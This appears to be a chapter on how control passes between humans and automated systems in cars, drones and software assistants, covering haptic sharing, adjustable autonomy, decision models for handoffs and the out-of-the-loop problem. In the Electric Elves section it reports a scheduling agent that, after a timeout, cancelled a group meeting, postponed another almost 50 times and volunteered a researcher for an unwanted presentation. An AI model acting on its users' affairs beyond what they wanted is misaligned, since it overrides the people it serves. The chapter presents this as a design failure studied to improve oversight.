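In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested haptic sharing with 11 people in a simple driving simulator. The car travelled at a constant 10 metres per second along a winding road with ten obstacles on the centreline. Each obstacle appeared when it was 40 metres away, which left about four seconds to steer round it. On every run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and two others from the machine. The participants knew this would happen, but not where.

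The drivers completed three runs under each of three arrangements. In the first, haptic sharing, they kept both hands on the wheel and could overpower the machine's steering at any time. In the second, the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the third, the driver steered until the machine predicted a collision and took over with a stiffer motor setting. The table shows how many obstacles the cars hit.

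| Who could detect the obstacle | Haptic sharing | Driver takes over by button | Machine takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) |
| Only the machine | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) |
| Only the driver | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 0 of 66 (0%) |
| All obstacles | 6 of 330 (1.8%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

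Driving alone, the humans and the machine each hit the 20% of obstacles that were hidden from them and no others. Every arrangement was therefore much better than a single driver. But each arrangement also produced a few collisions with obstacles that both could detect, which neither hit when driving alone.

In the third row, the machine had not detected the obstacle, so its torque pulled the car back towards the centreline and into the obstacle's path. Drivers sharing the wheel nearly always overcame this torque. But they left the centreline later than when both driver and machine could detect the obstacle, at 9.7 metres before it instead of 12.1, and they swung wider around it.

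Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic sharing gave the best overall performance. The collision counts only weakly support this, because the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. The arrangement made a clear difference only for obstacles hidden from the driver, where the machine's takeovers did much worse than either alternative. Participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel when the machine took over. When drivers avoided an obstacle, they kept significantly closer to the centreline with haptic sharing than under the other two arrangements, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

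The controller also made a left-right standoff less likely by recalculating its path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current steering angle. Once a driver had begun to turn left, the controller's next path would tend to go left too.

### Tight and loose reins

The H-metaphor, a design idea from 2003, compares the driver and car to a rider and a well-trained horse. The horse can follow a path and avoid obstacles on its own, and the rider can feel what it is doing through the reins. The rider can tighten the reins for closer control or loosen them to leave more to the horse.

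*Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers applied the idea first to aircraft and then to cars. With a *tight rein*, the pilot steers and the automation helps little unless it predicts danger, which it signals through displays and forces on the controls. With a *loose rein*, the automation flies the aircraft, but the pilot decides when to move from one manoeuvre to the next. In a car with a tight rein, the driver steers with some assistance and feels suggestions through the controls. With a loose rein, the car takes the lead, but the driver stays connected to it through the controls and starts the manoeuvres.

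The car version adds a *secured rein*, under which the automation temporarily has full control. According to the paper's text, the driver must still observe the traffic, but the diagram labels the driver as out of the loop. Either way, control is no longer shared, because only the automation is steering.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a written version of a debate the three held in their lectures. In it, de Winter objects that the metaphor does not explain how to build such a car, and that riding is difficult and has a high rate of injury. Abbink, who defends shared control, values the metaphor because horse and rider learn each other's habits and limits over time through the forces between them. Drivers may need a lot of practice before they can do the same with a car.

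### Varying the machine's stiffness continuously

A rider adjusts the reins constantly, whereas the motor in a basic haptic system has a fixed stiffness. Izadi and Ghasemi designed a controller that adjusts its own. It predicts how the wheel will move over the next tenth of a second and chooses stiffness and damping to minimise a cost, which in simplified form is

cost = *w*₁·|θₕ − θ| + *w*₂·|θₘ − θ| + *w*₃·|τ|

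added up over that tenth of a second. The first term is the distance between the wheel and the driver's target, the second is its distance from the machine's target, and the third is the torque between the two parties, which measures how hard they are fighting. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each term counts.

Izadi and Ghasemi simulated a driver and a machine steering toward opposite sides of an obstacle. When both had the same fixed stiffness, their torques cancelled and the wheel hardly moved, as the blending formula predicts. They then let the machine adapt its stiffness. For a driver with stiff arms, they set the controller's weights to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which gave no weight to the machine's own target and the most to reducing the conflict. The machine became less stiff, and the wheel followed the driver. For a driver with arms a tenth as stiff, they set the weights to 0,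 0.8 and 0.2. The machine became stiffer and the wheel moved close to the machine's target, but the conflict increased.

All these results come from simulation. The "driver" was a set of equations, and the controller already had the driver's intended angle and arm stiffness, which a real car would have to estimate. The design also treats stiff arms as a sign that the driver can manage, but a frightened driver might grip the wheel hard while steering the wrong way, like the student pilots that the FAA warns instructors about.

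Other designs try to infer the driver's intent. Flemisch and colleagues describe a method by Nishimura and others that checks whether the driver's steering is consistent with the machine's and which of them has the initiative. It adjusts the strength of the lane-keeping torque accordingly, so that the driver can change lanes smoothly without first switching the system off.

### Whether sharing avoids the problems of handoffs

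The main argument for sharing control is that a driver who is already steering does not have to take over suddenly when the machine fails. Only a few studies have compared sharing and trading control directly, but a 2008 simulator experiment supports this argument. Just before a curve, a simulated sensor failure removed the machine's steering without warning. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

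De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that a human who stays involved can still make errors. The evidence comes from another simulator study, in which a car had to steer around a pedestrian in an emergency. The researchers programmed the automation to steer correctly in some trials and into oncoming traffic in others. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them.

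| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 |
| Shared, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with weak guidance | 228 |

Shared control did badly because the driver still had to go along with the machine's correct steering. De Winter adds that the machine alone would do best even if it were right only 75% of the time, although by the same calculation it would then cause 250 collisions.

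The two experiments support sharing the steering in routine driving more strongly than sharing an emergency swerve. In the first, the driver had time to steer through an ordinary curve, and sharing helped because the driver was already steering. In the second, the driver had almost no time to react, so human involvement mainly slowed or weakened a good response. The emergency figures depend on an assumed failure rate.

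Sharing can also make a planned handoff more gradual. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) describes a simulator study in which 16 people took back the steering either at once or with steering help that the car reduced in stages. After a first phase of 2, 7 or 15 seconds, drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in their blind spot. They crashed half as often when the first phase lasted 15 seconds as when it lasted 2. But this comparison includes drivers who had no steering help during that phase, so it shows the benefit of extra time rather than of shared steering.

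Gradual transfer also caused confusion and conflict. Some drivers apparently thought the car was still in charge after it had asked them to take over. Half of the participants held their lane less steadily after strong steering help ended. Drivers who had started the handoff themselves applied about 46% more torque against the strong help than drivers whom the car had asked to take over. On average, participants believed they had most of the authority throughout and reported no difference between the forms of help, so feeling the machine's torque did not give them an accurate idea of who was in control. Maggi and colleagues argue that drivers' hands nonetheless responded to their actual share of authority.

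Sharing control has drawbacks in ordinary driving too. De Winter and colleagues cite a simulator study in which haptic guidance slightly reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane, from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Drivers also went faster with the guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, although the researchers could prevent this by weakening the torque at high speed. When a driver follows the machine's path closely, the forces may be too faint to feel, so the driver may not notice whether the system is on.

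A test-track experiment compared traded and shared control in a real car, using the same steering algorithm for both. The algorithm steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, which drivers preferred, they could correct the path and keep the system on, but had to push against the wheel.

Petermeijer, who mediates in the debate, accepts that sharing control keeps drivers physically engaged but finds little evidence that it keeps them mentally engaged. A driver might have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else. As a compromise, Petermeijer proposes sharing control on moderately complex roads, where the machine may fail without much notice, and trading it on simple roads, where the machine can warn the driver well in advance. This proposal is a hypothesis,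 and most of the evidence behind it comes from simulators.

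## Deciding when control should pass

Early researchers on adaptive automation looked for a trigger, such as an alarm or a sign that the operator was overloaded, to determine when control should pass between person and machine. But the person may not respond to the trigger, and switching has drawbacks of its own. Later researchers therefore treated the handoff as a decision, comparing the expected loss from passing control with the expected loss from leaving it where it is.

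### Events, measurements and models

Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger: critical events, measurements of the operator, and models that predict how the operator will cope.

Critical events are the simplest trigger to use. The designer assumes that a certain event will overload the operator, so the system changes the division of work when that event occurs. Aegis, a combat system for warships, works this way, with a small set of rules and several modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, weapon delivery is automatic except that the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system takes defensive action without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to respond. Such a system only has to detect the event. Its weakness is that it uses no information about the operator, and an event that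 overwhelms one operator may hardly trouble another.

Measurement triggers respond to the operator instead. In 1977 Rouse proposed moving functions back and forth to keep the operator's workload near an optimal level. Heart rate and pupil size are attractive measures because a supervising operator may take few actions that a computer could observe. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used the brain's electrical activity as the trigger in a realistic air traffic control setting. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that adds eye tracking, estimates a controller's vigilance, and adjusts the level of automation to match.

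These signals are hard to interpret. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a study of takeover requests in cars, warns that physiological estimates of workload are difficult to replicate and rely heavily on interpretation, so it adds a questionnaire. Measuring whether operators understand the situation is harder still. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) points out that many of the most thorough tests pause the task and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. This works in a simulator but not on a motorway. Inagaki also notes that sensors may react to brief fluctuations, that some operators dislike constant monitoring, and that a measurement may reveal a problem only after the operator needed help.

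*Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) describes a handoff, triggered by a measurement, that Inagaki missed on an expressway in Tokyo. Inagaki was playing a tense driver, gripping the wheel tightly while the lane-keeping system steered. The car's computer measured the torque on the wheel, classified the driver as not active enough and returned the steering. It announced this aloud, but Inagaki did not catch the message, and at the next gentle curve the car went straight on and crossed the lane boundary. The computer had not checked that the driver understood and accepted the handoff.

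Model-based triggers are meant to act before performance suffers. One type of model compares an operator's actions with known scripts and plans, and flags any that fit neither. Another treats the pilot as a single server with a queue of tasks, in which a large error on a display goes to the front. A third predicts that two tasks will interfere if both need the same mental resource, such as verbal processing. Designers can also use a leading indicator, for example worsening performance on a secondary task, which Kaber and Riley used as a sign that the operator would soon need help with the main one. All these triggers depend on a good model of the operator, which is difficult to build.

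### How long to wait for an answer

Even when the trigger is well timed, designers must decide how long the machine should wait for the human. Inagaki and colleagues simulated this decision for a car with adaptive cruise control following another at 100 km/h. The car in front brakes at 0.4 g, too hard for the cruise control's ordinary braking to handle. In one design, the system sounds an alert and waits two seconds for the driver before braking hard itself. In another, it sounds the alert and brakes hard at once.

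With 80 metres between the cars, neither design led to a collision in 5,000 runs under one set of assumptions about the driver. At 50 metres, the car that waited crashed in 1,280 runs and the car that braked immediately in none. In exactly 1,280 of the runs with waiting, the simulated driver had either become too inattentive to respond or panicked. The two seconds were no help to those drivers and used up the distance the car needed to stop. The number itself means little, since it depends on invented rules for how quickly a driver's attention fades, but it shows that a fixed waiting time can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. (Whether a car should brake without the driver's consent is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

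*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) addresses the same problem on a scale of minutes and hours. The system it describes, Electric Elves, gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. Among other things, Friday had to decide whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time, and whether to tell the others to start, wait or reschedule. The user could usually make a better decision than Friday but might not answer when asked.

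In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user and when to decide alone. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This helped but led to new failures. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A third volunteered Tambe for a presentation Tambe did not want to give.

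### Planning a sequence of handoffs

Scerri and colleagues replaced a single handoff with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. For example, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide. A strategy may also include a step that buys time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes.

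To compare strategies, the agent needs four estimates: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely the human is to answer by a given time, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy more time. The expected value of H(5)A is then, in outline,

(chance of an answer × quality of the human's decision) + (chance of no answer × quality of the agent's decision) − expected cost of waiting

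Suppose the human's decision is worth 50 points and the agent's 15, and each minute of waiting subtracts one point. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer in their offices, but an hour when the Friday agent contacted them on a handheld device. They also assumed that the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same no matter how long the agent has already waited. A user would then reply within five minutes 63% of the time in the office, but only 8% of the time on a handheld device.

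| Strategy | Value with user in office | Value with user on handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 15 | 15 |
| Ask, then agent decides after 5 minutes | 34 | 13 |
| Ask and wait as long as necessary | 45 | −10 |

In this example, the five-minute limit is never the best choice. In the office, waiting loses an average of 5 points and gains 35. After five minutes of silence, the expected further wait is still five minutes, so the agent has no reason to stop waiting. With the handheld device, waiting loses an average of 60 points, so the agent should not ask at all.

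Taking back control makes sense if waiting does more harm the longer it lasts, or if a long silence makes an answer less likely. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that the agent should eventually take control back if, at some point, the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. Meetings often satisfy this condition, because waiting does little harm the day before but a lot once everyone is in the room.

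The group's own estimates, which assumed that the harm from waiting rises exponentially, favoured asking first and then deciding. For a small meeting with the user in the office, this strategy scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than deciding at once. Waiting indefinitely for a large meeting scored below minus seven trillion even with the user in the office. No meeting could involve that much harm, so the exponential formula is plausible only for short waits.

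Delaying to give the user more time to reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. If the user is very unlikely to reply, the delay has a downside and no benefit, and if the user is about to reply anyway, it is unnecessary. Repeated delays also annoy people, so the final system gave each delay a larger penalty than the last and ruled out a fourth.

### What happened when people used it

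The researchers used a Markov decision process to choose among strategies as circumstances changed. This type of model assigns probabilities and rewards to moves between states and finds the best action in each state. Each meeting had 2,800 states, covering details such as the time, the user's location and any reply, so Friday could change its plan when a user left the office.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, though it sometimes asked users a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

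Users could also restrict Friday directly. One constraint stopped it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether the user would attend. Another stopped it from moving meetings to lunchtime. The planning algorithm then looked for the best strategy within these limits, so a user could reserve authority over changes in particular situations without estimating any probabilities.

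In tests with different penalties for rescheduling a meeting, Friday asked the user most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was small, a mistake mattered little, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very large, Friday could confidently leave the meeting where it was.

For choosing a presenter, three lines of code that asked and then decided gave nearly the same results as the full model, because the penalties and response times hardly changed from week to week. In simulations with randomly chosen groups of decision makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. It was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait if waiting carried almost no penalty, or to give that party a brief chance and then act if penalties rose quickly.

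The evidence from Electric Elves comes from one research group's experience before and after a software change, and the worst outcome was a cancelled meeting. The model also treats any answer from the user as correct. That is reasonable when Friday prompts people about their own plans, but much less so when a car prompts a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

### Putting a cost on switching

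Friday's users mostly waited to be asked. A driver or drone operator can usually take control at any time, but might not do so even when it would help. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in its Flip-Team model.

The model is always in one of two modes, human control or machine control. Each mode has a running cost, which might combine tracking error and energy use. Switching adds further costs, *h* for the human's part in a switch and *a* for the machine's. (This *a* is not the driver's weight in the blending formula.) The switching costs represent such things as the mental effort of changing tasks and the risk of the transition. The human and the machine share the goal of minimising the total cost.

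The rules for switching give the human more authority. If the human has control, the machine can take over only when both agree. If the machine has control, three options are worth considering. They can leave the machine in control. The human can try to override the machine, which succeeds with probability *p*. Or the machine can request a handoff and the human can take over, in which case control is certain to pass.

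Let *V*ₕ be the expected future cost if the human has control at the next step, and *V*ₘ the expected future cost if the machine has it. Both assume the best choice of later switches, so the calculation works backwards from the final step. The future saving from human control is *D* = *V*ₘ − *V*ₕ.

| Choice while the machine has control | Expected cost from the next step on | Cost relative to staying put |
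|---|---|---|
| Stay put | *V*ₘ | 0 |
| Human override | *pV*ₕ + (1 − *p*)*V*ₘ + *h* | *h* − *pD* |
| Agreed handoff | *V*ₕ + *h* + *a* | *h* + *a* − *D* |

The last column is each cost minus *V*ₘ. An override brings only a fraction *p* of the saving, because the machine keeps control the rest of the time. An agreed handoff brings the full saving but adds the machine's switching cost. In a fourth combination, the machine requests a handoff and the human does nothing. The cost is then *a* higher than for staying put, so this combination is never the best choice.

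Suppose *h* = 2 and *a* = 3. An attentive operator has *p* = 0.8 and an inattentive one has *p* = 0.2.

| Saving *D* | Probability *p* | Stay put | Human override | Agreed handoff | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | 1 | Override |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Stay put |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 | −4.4 | −3 | Override |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −3 | Agreed handoff |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0 | −10.8 | −11 | Agreed handoff |

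At *D* = 4, the attentive operator should override the machine. With the inattentive operator, leaving the machine in control has the lowest cost, even though the human would do better once in charge. At *D* = 8, the saving justifies the extra cost of an agreed handoff, which is certain to happen. At *D* = 16, an agreed handoff is slightly better even for the attentive operator, because a one-in-five chance of losing the saving is an average loss of 3.2, while the machine's request has a cost of only 3.

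In general, an override is better than staying put when *D* is greater than *h*/*p*, and an agreed handoff is better than staying put when *D* is greater than *h* + *a*. An agreed handoff is better than an override when *D* is greater than *a*/(1 − *p*). All three thresholds are equal when

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *a*)

which is 0.4 in this example. Below that value, an override is never the cheapest choice. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator, or making it easier to take over, when *p* is too low.

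If the human already has control, *p* does not matter, because control passes to the machine only by agreement. With the same switching costs, the human should keep control unless the machine would save more than 5. An attentive operator should take control from the machine when human control would save more than 2.5. Between these limits, whoever has control should keep it, which prevents control from passing back and forth over small differences.

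### A disagreement over the thresholds

The thresholds printed in the paper do not fully match its table of costs. By those costs, the machine and the inattentive operator should agree a handoff once *D* exceeds *h* + *a*, which is 5. According to the written explanation, the machine keeps control whenever *D* is less than *h*/*p*, which is 10 for this operator. It would therefore keep control at *D* = 8, although an agreed handoff would save 3. The formula can also be read as letting the machine keep control only when *D* is no more than *a*/(1 − *p*), which is 3.75. On that reading, they should agree a handoff at *D* = 4, although this costs 1 more than leaving the machine in control.

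The mismatch seems to come from the proof, which *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) gives in full. The proof identifies Nash equilibria, so it covers only changes that one party makes alone. Both parties must change at once to move from staying put to an agreed handoff, and the proof never compares those two options.

In the example with *D* = 8 and *p* = 0.2, if both parties start by doing nothing, the human would add 0.4 to the cost by trying to override alone, and the machine would add 3 by requesting a handoff that the human ignored. Neither has a reason to act first, even though both would benefit from acting together. A team that shares a goal can therefore miss a useful handoff if it has no way to coordinate.

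### A simulated drone

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, descending to a target height. The flight had 30 steps of a tenth of a second each. Two mathematical controllers stood in for the human and the machine. The "human" reached the target faster than the machine but at a higher cost. They set *p* to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the rest. They compared four strategies, averaging the costs over 1,000 flights with different starting conditions.

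| Strategy | Average total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results do not support. The simple error limit, a measurement trigger of the kind Inagaki describes, did worse than never switching. It did not account for the cost of switching or whether the human was likely to act.

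This is weak evidence about real operators. The flight lasts three seconds, which would give a person little time to take control and hand it back. Switching costs also grow with the square of the drone's distance from its target state, so they nearly vanish as the drone settles at the right height. That makes the mathematics easier, but the effort of taking over is unlikely to disappear in this way. The paper also describes the human as overriding the machine early in the flight, when *p* was 0.3, but with the switching costs used, its own rule excludes overrides when *p* is below 0.6.

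### Estimating whether the human will act

The probability *p* is the hardest part of the model to apply. Banik and Hovakimyan have not calibrated it on real operators, and they acknowledge in their 2025 paper that nobody can measure it directly. They propose estimating it from how often the operator takes over when the machine has control and has not requested a handoff. If an operator took over on 6 of 20 such occasions, the estimate would be 0.3. A second version of the estimate gives more weight to recent behaviour.

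But operators also leave the machine alone when it is working well. Someone who watches closely and sees no reason to intervene would get the same low estimate as someone who has fallen asleep. The method would then recommend alerting both, and would treat the attentive operator as unreliable in an emergency. A better estimate would count only occasions when the operator had good reason to intervene, but such occasions are rare in a reliable system.

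The role of *p* in the costs is also questionable. The model counts *h* in full whenever an override is chosen, even if the human then fails to take over. If the cost arose only when the human did take over, the expected cost relative to staying put would be *p*(*h* − *D*), so an override would be better whenever *D* exceeded *h*, however small *p* was. At *D* = 4, even the inattentive operator should then try to override. The original version makes sense if *h* is mainly the cost of getting ready to intervene, but less sense if it is mainly the effort and risk of taking the controls.

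The 2025 paper suggests that *p* may be below 1 because the human and the machine have slightly different objectives. It therefore offers another version of the model, in which overrides always succeed but each party has its own costs. This removes *p*, but the designer then has to find out the operator's costs.

The switching rule can also be learned from experience. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* describes an algorithm that starts without knowing how each party acts or how the environment responds, and keeps a range of plausible values for both. As it gathers data, its average shortfall from the best possible switching rule shrinks towards zero. *Shared Autonomy*, by Banik and Hovakimyan, also proposes learning the future costs from data, and extends its model to AI assistants. Learning avoids having to guess the costs in advance, but the algorithm will make some poor handoffs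 while it learns, any of which could cause a crash if it is learning on the road rather than in a simulator.

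## Why a supervising human loses effective control

In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, a single probability, *p*, is the chance that a human who tries to take control will succeed. The model doesn't explain why *p* might be low. The driver of a Level 2 car has full authority to override it at any moment, but the ability to do so can fade over a few minutes of smooth driving or over years of relying on the machine. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually attribute it to falling vigilance, overreliance, loss of situation awareness, loss of practised skill and confusion about which mode the machine is in. Some add a weakened feeling of being in control.

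### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

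Even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. An operator also cannot easily check a computer's decisions as they happen if the designers chose the computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can.

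To take over from an automatic system, an operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process and skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an automatic system fails, the operator may have only seconds to take over. Such failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so an operator who has had less practice needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

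### Vigilance and overreliance

The half-hour limit comes from work by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. Their detection rate fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour.

People also miss rare events even when they haven't been watching for long. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to reach 80% accuracy. In another experiment, where only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. The situation of a driver supervising a reliable car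 is closer to the second experiment.

Overreliance means using an automatic system without monitoring it properly, or where it was not designed to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor an automatic system in a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. When the gauges were their only task, they caught these faults very efficiently whatever the system's reliability.

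The participants could therefore monitor the gauges, but stopped doing so when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently. Neville Moray and Inagaki later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to look away from each of them some of the time, so they may miss a failure even if they check every display as often as they should.

That defence applies less well to a driver whose only assigned task is to watch the road. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB also cites a survey of owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. The share comfortable treating the car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the manufacturers.

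### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is predicting what will happen next. (These are unrelated to the SAE levels.) A driver at night may see two red lights ahead, understand that they belong to a stationary car, and predict a collision in six seconds. A driver who reaches only level 1 sees the lights but doesn't know that they are a reason to brake.

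Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects this awareness. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The five levels of control ranged from working unaided, through recommendations the participant could accept or reject, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

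In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, participants who had used full automation made decisions more slowly after it failed than those who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Participants with automation perceived the basic facts as well as manual workers did, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the problem mainly to the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one, since just failing to watch should have impaired perception too.

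The task was much less urgent than steering, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of how long a driver would take at motorway speed. The difference between perceiving and understanding matters more, because a warning that makes a driver look up lets them see the scene, but they still need time to understand it.

### Loss of skill

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested Bainbridge's prediction about skill by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising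 a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

This partly supports Bainbridge. Years of automated flying had weakened the pilots' manual flying skills less than their habit of working out where they were and what came next. Practising manual landings would not necessarily restore that habit.

### Mode confusion

An operator can be alert and skilled and still be wrong about what the machine will do, because the same input has different effects in different modes. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died. One of the likelier explanations is that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The same knob set both values,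 and the display showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the rate.

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has two modes that look very similar from the driver's seat. The hands-free mode works on mapped motorways at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). The hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). If a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode. Icons on the instrument panel show which mode is on.

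BlueCruise also changes its behaviour without any icon showing the change. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the 2022 Mustang Mach-E's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit to stop the car from braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, according to the NTSB. A driver whose car has often stopped behind stationary traffic at lower speeds could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70 mph.

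People may disagree about which mode a vehicle was in even after a crash. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes a Ford pickup that accelerated on a motorway exit in Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver blamed the cruise control, and the passenger, a Ford engineer, told the company that BlueCruise would not switch off. Ford replied that its data showed neither system active in the last 20 seconds and the accelerator fully pressed, which would mean that the driver had sole control without knowing it.

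### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. They then looked at routine performance, workload, situation awareness and performance after the automation failed.

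More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse after a failure. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In a car, this is roughly the difference between showing the driver a gap in the traffic and deciding to move into it.

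Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that it would hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), their experiment with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator did not show the predicted trade-off. Professionals have years of training, work in crews and have many sources of information besides the automation, so they may stay involved where a student at a computer would not.

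Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen unsuitable automation, not measured routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and perhaps used too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did show some of the predicted pattern.

These objections weaken the claim that professionals are immune, but they don't show that professionals suffer the full effect. The results from pilots in the 747 simulator suggest that experience protects some abilities but not others. The laboratory findings probably apply better to car drivers than to plant operators, because drivers have little training, no crew, and often nothing to do except watch.

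### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

Shortly before 10 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h), 5 mph above the limit, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

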